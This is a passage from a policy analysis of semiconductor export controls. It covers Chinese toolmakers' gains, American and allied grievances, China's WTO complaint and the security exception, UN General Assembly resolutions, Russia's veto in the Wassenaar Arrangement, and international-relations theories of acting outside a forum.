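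In a separate dispute, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, on 30 September 2025 because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages a large share of the company's chips, and carmakers in Europe and Japan warned of production stoppages.

Threats can matter as much as restrictions. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further limited the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan tightened its controls the following year anyway. But a government that expects retaliation has another reason to let someone else act first, which the worked example leaves out. If Chinese retaliation for joining the ban cost Japan $400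 million, Japan's $300 million gain would become a $100 million loss, and Japan would be better off if neither country had acted.

### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers can also take lost sales. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts their share of the Chinese market at 6 per cent in 2020 and 14 per cent in 2023. By the second quarter of 2025 it had reached 21 per cent, according to Caixin Global, and some new production lines used Chinese machines for up to 40 per cent of their equipment. China spent nearly $50 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, so each percentage point is worth about $500 million a year to foreign companies.

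The controls are only one cause of China's effort to build its own chipmaking tools. In 2015, long before the chip rules, a Chinese government roadmap called for immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China's main state investment fund for chips has raised about $100 billion since 2014. The committee concludes that stricter controls would make little difference to this effort, because Beijing already gives it the highest priority and Chinese toolmakers may be unable to use more money.

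ASML disagrees. In October 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines, according to Zhang. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that at about the same time Christophe Fouquet, ASML's current chief executive, dismissed the threat from Chinese lithography companies, saying they had made little progress and lacked motivation. Both statements can be true, since a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to use an inferior local machine.

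ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, but the argument has some force. Besides money, toolmakers need factories that will try early versions of their machines and report the faults, and a ban on foreign machines would give Chinese toolmakers such factories. Experience in lithography suggests that developing competitive machines could still take a long time. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, yet it had no commercially viable EUV or immersion machine of its own by late 2025, when SMIC was reportedly testing a DUV prototype. In etching and cleaning, where Chinese companies are already competitive, the cost to foreign suppliers is likely to come sooner and to last.

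### The American complaint: competitors keep the customers

American toolmakers complain that they must refuse Chinese customers whom Japanese and Dutch companies can still supply. The committee's figures support them. It counted sales to Chinese companies that were on any of three American blacklists at the time of sale. Applied, Lam and KLA together sold these companies $786 million of equipment in 2024, 56 per cent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the combined sales of these two had more than tripled since 2022.

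However, much of the $4.2 billion was not backfilling, because ASML accounted for about 70 per cent of it, mostly from a kind of machine that no American company makes. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion better indicates what American companies could have lost to a foreign competitor, though even that includes products, such as its coating machines, in which it has few rivals.

The American companies also found other Chinese customers. Lam's sales to blacklisted companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to companies that Washington would soon blacklist rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of these buyers were proxies for the blacklisted ones. It calculated that companies on the lists by February 2025, regardless of when Washington added them, accounted for 20 per cent of 2024 worldwide revenue at two American toolmakers and 19 per cent at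 ASML and Tokyo Electron combined.

The complaint is therefore right about the rules but overstates the commercial damage. In 2024 China's share of sales was about as high at Lam and KLA as at Tokyo Electron. The bigger failure was in security, because blacklisted factories could still get equipment from abroad and new factories could get it from American companies too.

Servicing is a stronger grievance for American companies. They and American engineers need a licence to maintain machines at advanced Chinese factories, while their Japanese and Dutch competitors often do not need an American one. The Dutch company ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, which it is reportedly upgrading. At Applied Materials, servicing and spare parts bring in about a fifth of the company's revenue. A customer that cannot rely on its supplier for repairs also has good reason to buy its next machine from someone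 else.

### The allies' complaint: Washington's line and Washington's exceptions

The timing of Dutch and Japanese export controls suggests that Washington often decides what the two countries' companies may sell, though their ministers avoid saying so. Some Europeans also suspect Washington of a commercial motive. CSIS notes that a wider group of countries could help ensure that controls do not "disproportionately benefit U.S. firms".

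Washington restricted its own toolmakers first and most heavily, so the figures give little support to the idea that it designed the tool controls to help them. But it has been less strict in practice than its rhetoric suggests. The committee obtained records of licence applications for sales to SMIC and its affiliates, which BIS had blacklisted in 2020. One toolmaker applied 196 times between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 110 applications and refused 22. Another applied 66 times, and BIS approved 39 applications and refused five. The machines were very likely for older kinds of chip, which BIS had said it would consider case by case. Still, an ally could reasonably cite this record when Washington presses it to refuse nearly everything.

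The complaint is strongest for AI chips. Washington is willing to license H200 sales to China, and to take a quarter of the revenue, while asking the Dutch not to sell China lithography machines several generations behind the best. The H200 also contains high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix generally cannot sell separately to Chinese chip designers. American officials can reply that a chip adds to China's computing power once, whereas a lithography machine can help make chips for many years. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it does not explain why the exception should favour the American product.

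Allies are also right that Washington offers no direct compensation. They have received some indirect benefits, because American subsidies for new chip factories have created customers for Dutch and Japanese tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP proposes going further, with lower tariffs, joint investment and rules to keep Chinese tools out of factories that use allied ones. It also accepts that all the allied toolmakers should share the short-term losses equally.

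In the worked example, once the United States has banned its own sales, Japan's participation is worth $700 million to Washington, because it turns a loss of $600 million into a gain of $100 million. Joining costs Japan $300 million compared with staying out, so any payment from Washington between $300 million and $700 million would leave both countries better off than if the United States acted alone. The MATCH Act would instead threaten to apply American law to the ally's sales, which costs Washington much less than paying and leaves the ally to bear the loss.

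## Whether controls made outside the forum are legitimate

People who call an export control illegitimate may mean that it is unlawful, that the countries it affects do not accept it, or that the government behind it followed an unfair procedure. One of these objections can apply without the others. China has protested the Dutch lithography rule, for example, although the rule has a clear basis in Dutch law.

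The Wassenaar Arrangement poses no legal obstacle to controls made outside it. Its founding document leaves export decisions to each government, and even compliance with the agreed lists is voluntary, as Casey notes. Members promised not to direct the Arrangement against any state, but that promise covers only their joint actions, not their national policies. China could not invoke the promise anyway because it does not belong to the Arrangement, but it does belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are binding.

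### China's complaint at the WTO

On 12 December 2022, two months after the American chip rules, China asked the United States for formal consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute. The case, DS615, rests mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on trade in goods. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to the same goods bound for any other member. Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports other than taxes and duties. A licence requirement aimed at China, with a presumption of denial, appears to conflict with both. But governments have very rarely brought such cases, according to *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026), and no ruling has settled whether a security-based export control breaks Article I.

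China also complained about procedure. GATT members must publish trade rules promptly, and China alleged that Washington had told certain chip companies to apply for licences before it published the new requirements. China was presumably referring to letters like the one Nvidia received in August 2022.

In the official Spanish text of the request, the WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), China counts about 2,800 items on the American control list and about 1,800 under what it calls the international export control regime. It concludes that the United States controls about 1,000 items on its own. A footnote lists a UN Security Council resolution and the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as examples of the international regime, but does not mention the Wassenaar Arrangement. China was using agreed controls as a benchmark without endorsing Wassenaar, to which it does not belong.

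China's best evidence was about American motives. It cited the Export Control Reform Act, which makes it US policy to maintain American leadership in science and technology, and Jake Sullivan's speech about keeping the largest possible lead. China argued that controls with this aim were disguised restrictions on trade.

The United States agreed to consultations but replied that national security was a political matter the WTO could not review. Russia asked to join, and the United States refused because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It accepted a similar request from Taiwan, which had cited its 26 per cent share of the world's semiconductor revenue, according to a letter from the US trade representative (USTR 2023).

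At a WTO meeting in April 2023, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to confirm that they had an agreement on chip exports and to notify the WTO of it, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. China also amended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, after BIS had issued its new rules on chipmaking tools. When Jaffe published his analysis in April 2026, the case had not gone to a panel, the group of experts who would judge it, although WTO rules would normally have let China ask for one 60 days after its first request.

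One likely reason for the delay is that China would gain little from winning. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which now has no members, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. China may also be wary of the precedent. It now restricts its own exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, and a strict ruling against the United States would make those restrictions harder to defend.

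### How panels have read the security exception

The American defence depends on Article XXI of the GATT, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern trade in nuclear materials, arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

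Governments first argued about the legitimacy of such controls in 1949, when the United States was requiring licences for exports to Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia, then a GATT member, objected that it was restricting goods with mere "war potential", a category that could include practically everything. China makes much the same objection to chip controls today. GATT members rejected the Czechoslovak complaint by 17 votes to 1 on security grounds, without deciding whether the licences broke Article I.

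No panel ruled on the security exception until 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after seizing Crimea, and it argued that the WTO could not review a security measure at all. The United States largely agreed with Russia, while China supported a limited review. The panel held that a government may judge what is necessary for its security if it acts in good faith and the measure is plausibly connected to the interest it is meant to protect. But the panel itself decides, as a question of fact, whether there is a war or emergency. It found that there was one and ruled for Russia.

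Later panels have deferred less to governments. In 2020 a panel applied an identical clause in the WTO's intellectual property agreement to Saudi Arabia, which had refused to prosecute a broadcaster for pirating a Qatari network's programmes. Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism, but the panel found no plausible connection between that aim and the refusal to prosecute.

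In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. The panels held that an emergency had to be something like a breakdown in relations between states, and that the United States had not shown one. The steel rulings were issued three days before China filed its chip complaint. Trade Law Daily (2024) reported that the Hong Kong case was still unresolved in September 2024 because there was no functioning Appellate Body.

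Jaffe calls the merits of China's case "a close call". He expects a panel to accept the American security interest in chips and its connection to the controls, but he expects the United States to struggle to prove an emergency. He thinks it would do better to argue that the chips may supply China's armed forces. No panel has yet had to define what counts as supplying a military. Kentaro Ikeda, a legal scholar whose work Jaffe discusses, has proposed that this should depend on how likely an item is to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and widely used it is, and whether there is military tension between the countries. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought Nvidia chips despite the controls, which would help the United States show that the chips are likely to reach a military.

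American policy since January 2026 has probably weakened the defence, because a government that licenses H200 sales for a share of the revenue will find it harder to present its controls as a military precaution. A panel might still accept the defence, since panels have required little more than a plausible connection between a measure and security interests.

The Dutch and Japanese controls look safer under Article I because they require licences for nearly every destination. Japan's system is still vulnerable on one point, since exporters can get bulk licences for 42 favoured destinations but not for China. South Korea complained to the WTO about a similar difference in 2019, when Japan stopped allowing bulk licences for chipmaking chemicals exported to South Korea, but it withdrew the case in March 2023 before any ruling. Neutral wording does not protect the controls under Article XI,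 which covers export restrictions whether or not they discriminate.

Two legal questions are separate from this dispute. One is whether the European Union applied its own Article 17 too broadly, which is a matter for the EU's courts. The other, which is harder, is whether the United States may require licences for sales between foreign companies because American technology helped make the goods. China calls this practice "long-arm jurisdiction", and Jaffe leaves the extraterritorial effects of export controls to later research. No international tribunal has yet ruled on whether the chip controls are lawful.

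### China's campaign at the United Nations

China has made more progress in the UN General Assembly, where it needs only a majority. Since 2021 it has submitted four resolutions on the peaceful use of technology. They are not binding, but they let governments other than the United States and its allies register a complaint. In *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), the foreign ministry called the peaceful use of science and technology an inalienable right of all countries.

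The first resolution received 78 votes in favour in 2021, the second 94 in 2022 and the third 105 in December 2024, according to SIPRI (2024). The 2022 text expressed concern that undue restrictions on trade "persist", whereas the 2024 text described them as "increasing" and referred to unilateral measures that violate international law. It added that states were using the export control arrangements for this purpose. China softened its position on access to the regimes, calling in 2022 for them to be open to every state but asking in 2024 only that they be transparent and inclusive within their mandates.

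The General Assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said without giving figures that it had again passed by a large margin, and that the world did not want a "technological iron curtain", Xinhua reported. When the resolution passed in committee five weeks earlier, the ministry said that the text urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

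These votes are evidence of widespread discontent, but weaker evidence that most countries oppose the chip controls in particular. SIPRI found that developing countries complained more about national export controls and Western sanctions than about the multilateral regimes. Many also feel that richer states have not kept promises in the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties to share technology for peaceful purposes. Support was lower for the resolution's most pointed paragraph, which criticises export restrictions. A General Assembly committee voted on it separately in November 2024 and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions (United Nations, 2024).

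The Wassenaar members outside the Western alliances were divided. Russia and South Africa supported all three resolutions up to 2024, while India and Mexico abstained. Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against. India neither endorsed China's criticism nor defended the controls. Because India has often resisted Western trade restrictions, its refusal to endorse the criticism suggests that China does not speak for everyone outside the alliances.

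Western governments have replied that the regimes benefit every country, for example by providing control lists that any country can copy. Some cite studies in which countries that adopt export controls also trade more in high-technology goods, but countries with a lot of such trade may just have more reason to adopt controls. The reply also defends the regimes rather than controls made outside them, so it does little to justify those controls to a Malaysian company that needs an American licence because BIS considers its country a diversion risk. Such a company would also find it hard to explain why the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to none of the regimes, has the status of a close partner.

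### European reluctance to name China

European governments have accepted controls more readily than the American reasons for them. They are reluctant to provoke Beijing, so they officially explain the controls in terms of the export control system. Britain said it wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", according to CSIS, and Norway said that controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt them.

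Export controls that do not name a country still constrain the government that adopts them, even when everyone knows the expected buyer is China. A Dutch minister who has told parliament that officials judge every application on its merits will find it awkward to refuse all of China's applications. The neutral wording also lets a government apply the same control to an unexpected buyer elsewhere.

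Allied acceptance also has practical value for the United States. SWP warned that governments that resent extraterritorial controls may withhold cooperation on other matters or quietly tolerate evasion by their own companies.

### A veto held by a state at war

Russia can defend its veto by citing the consensus rule alone, which does not require a member to have good reasons for objecting. CSIS reports that Russia values its membership partly as a mark of international status. Russia also co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution, which criticised others for unduly restricting trade.

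The obvious reply is that a state at war with its neighbour has a weak claim to decide what other countries control. Ukraine is also a member of the Arrangement, which exists to prevent destabilising accumulations of arms. When Russia vetoes a control on technology that its own forces could use, it is deciding a matter in which it has a direct interest. On fairness alone, this reply seems right. Consensus is meant to protect members from having obligations forced on them, and Russia, which treats the dual-use list only as a reference, would lose little by accepting a new entry.

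But this reply is limited, because even if Russia's objection should not count, other members may also have opposed the blocked drafts. It also applies only to proposals that Russia blocked. The United States apparently had not proposed its AI chip controls to the Arrangement before imposing them in October 2022, so it cannot use Russia's conduct there to justify acting outside the forum.

*A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (European Studies Unit, 2024) summarises a meeting in Belgium in October 2023, where experts from governments, universities and industry looked for fairer ways to deal with Russia. One idea was a new regime that would exclude states in breach of the UN Charter, as shown by General Assembly votes such as the one in March 2022 condemning the invasion of Ukraine. Some participants thought this would be more legitimate than a club based on shared values,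 because every country has a vote in the Assembly. Others objected that it is for the Security Council to decide who has broken the Charter, and that Russia could go on trading in sensitive goods outside the regime.

A coalition that cites the Assembly's authority to justify excluding Russia would also have to explain why it ignores the Assembly's resolutions against export restrictions.

The experts also considered replacing consensus with majority voting. That would end Russia's veto, but the regimes are voluntary, and a government outvoted on a control could decline to enact it. A majority could therefore decide what goes on the list without getting the wide adoption that makes a listing valuable.

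### Who gets a say

The Wassenaar Arrangement's own procedure is only partly fair. Its 42 members each have an equal say, which is more than License Exception IEC offers, but they negotiate in secret. China, Taiwan and Malaysia are not members, although the lists affect their companies.

BIS is more open than the Wassenaar Arrangement in some ways. It publishes its rules with a long explanation, and anyone, including a foreign company, may comment. In October 2023 it answered many of the comments on its first chip rule and changed some provisions. However, the main controls were already in force when the public could first comment, and BIS imposed some restrictions on Nvidia by private letter. Allies also have much less power to stop an American control than a Wassenaar one.

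### Four theories of leaving a forum

Forum shopping is the best known of several terms that scholars of international relations use for what governments do when a forum does not give them what they want, but it describes the chip controls poorly. Marc Busch's *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007) examined governments that could take a trade complaint to either the WTO or a regional body, and that considered the likely ruling and its later effects when choosing. The United States had no second forum with authority over dual-use goods, and it used its own law.

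Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) examines the practice of moving rule-making from one international setting to another in order to change the rules. In Helfer's example, developing countries that disliked the WTO's patent rules raised intellectual property in bodies concerned with biodiversity, public health and human rights, where they had more influence. China's campaign at the United Nations fits this description better than anything the United States has done. China has no vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it has taken the subject of export controls to the United Nations, where it can win votes. The foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) lists strengthening the role of the United Nations among the resolution's aims.

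Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) uses its title as a broader term, for cases where a dissatisfied coalition challenges the rules or practices of one multilateral institution through another, existing or new. The fifth regime that Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed would have been a clear case if governments had created it. Among existing controls, the EU's common list comes closest, because 27 countries used it to adopt together what the Arrangement could not. But the EU presents the new entries as Wassenaar commitments, so it is getting around the consensus rule without disputing the Arrangement's purpose. License Exception IEC does not qualify, because BIS alone decides which countries are in the table.

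Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) offers the best account of American pressure on allies. Gruber argues that governments join international arrangements that leave them worse off because some other states have "go-it-alone power". These states can proceed without the rest, and doing so makes the old situation unavailable. The remaining states then join because staying out would be even worse, although they would have preferred to keep things as they were.

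For example, once BIS had claimed authority over some of ASML's sales of older immersion lithography machines, the Dutch government could only decide whether Washington or The Hague would issue the licence, and in 2024 it chose The Hague. The MATCH Act would put allies in the same position for a much wider range of tools. This is the same mechanism Gruber described in agreements such as the European Monetary System, although the United States has founded no institution here.

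His theory does not fit the controls on quantum computers. Spain, France and Britain listed them before the United States did, so no American rule had forced them to act. The simplest explanation is that these governments wanted the controls, had helped to draft them, and adopted them on their own when the Plenary could not.

Allied consent is stronger evidence of legitimacy when the ally was free to ignore the control, because adopting it then shows acceptance. The Dutch extension of 2024 shows only that the government preferred its own licence to an American one. The government may also have wanted the control for its own sake, as the minister said, but the decision alone is not evidence of that.

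### Does the new practice preserve the forum or empty it?

Allied governments still belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, attend its meetings, take their control texts from its experts and refer to it when they legislate.

This can be seen as loyalty under difficult conditions. The drafts are ready for adoption if Russia's position ever changes. Meanwhile, members can act on urgent matters, so they have less reason to abandon the Arrangement in frustration. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing arms and export control instruments, and took this as a sign that many states still value them. At the Belgian meeting, the arguments for keeping the regimes unchanged included their broad political legitimacy and the advantage of having the main suppliers of dual-use goods in the same forum. Work such as reviewing guidance and exchanging good practice was continuing normally.

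The opposing argument is that controls made outside the forum weaken the members left out of them. Under a consensus rule, a government proposing a control has to satisfy sceptical members, perhaps by raising a threshold or dropping an item. If it can adopt the control with a dozen allies instead, it has less reason to compromise with India or Türkiye, and those members lose some of the influence their seats gave them. The public list also becomes less useful to the countries that copy it. Participants at the Belgian meeting warned that small regimes of this kind make it harder to establish the same rules for everyone.

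Allies may damage the Arrangement when they present their own controls as Wassenaar commitments, because doing so lends support to the claim in the 2024 UN resolution that states use the regimes to impose undue restrictions. SIPRI saw little sign that the resolutions had affected the regimes' work up to December 2024. It was more concerned about the longer term, because many countries that voted for the resolutions or abstained have based their export controls on the regimes' lists. If those countries stopped following the lists, the Arrangement would lose much of its reach even if its membership stayed the same.

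CSIS quotes the political scientist Arthur Stein, who argued that a regime lasts as long as the interests that created it and may change or dissolve when those interests shift. Several of the interests behind the Wassenaar Arrangement no longer exist. Its founders wanted to bring Russia into a common system, and most of them saw China as a market. But governments still want a shared technical text, and no other body produces one that Indian and Turkish officials have helped to write.

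The case for preservation is stronger for quantum computers and most chipmaking tools than for AI chips. Russia's veto harmed the Arrangement, and the allies have kept its drafting work useful. The EU's second round of additions in 2026 suggests that members were still making commitments in Vienna three years after the first national lists. But BIS has changed its policy on AI chips repeatedly since it promised in 2023 to submit its controls to the Arrangement. No forum of 42 states could update a list that often, and the American government no longer seems to expect it to. The reported American restrictions on travel to Wassenaar meetings may weaken the Arrangement more than any national list, because the other members can work around a Russian veto more easily than they can replace American engineers.
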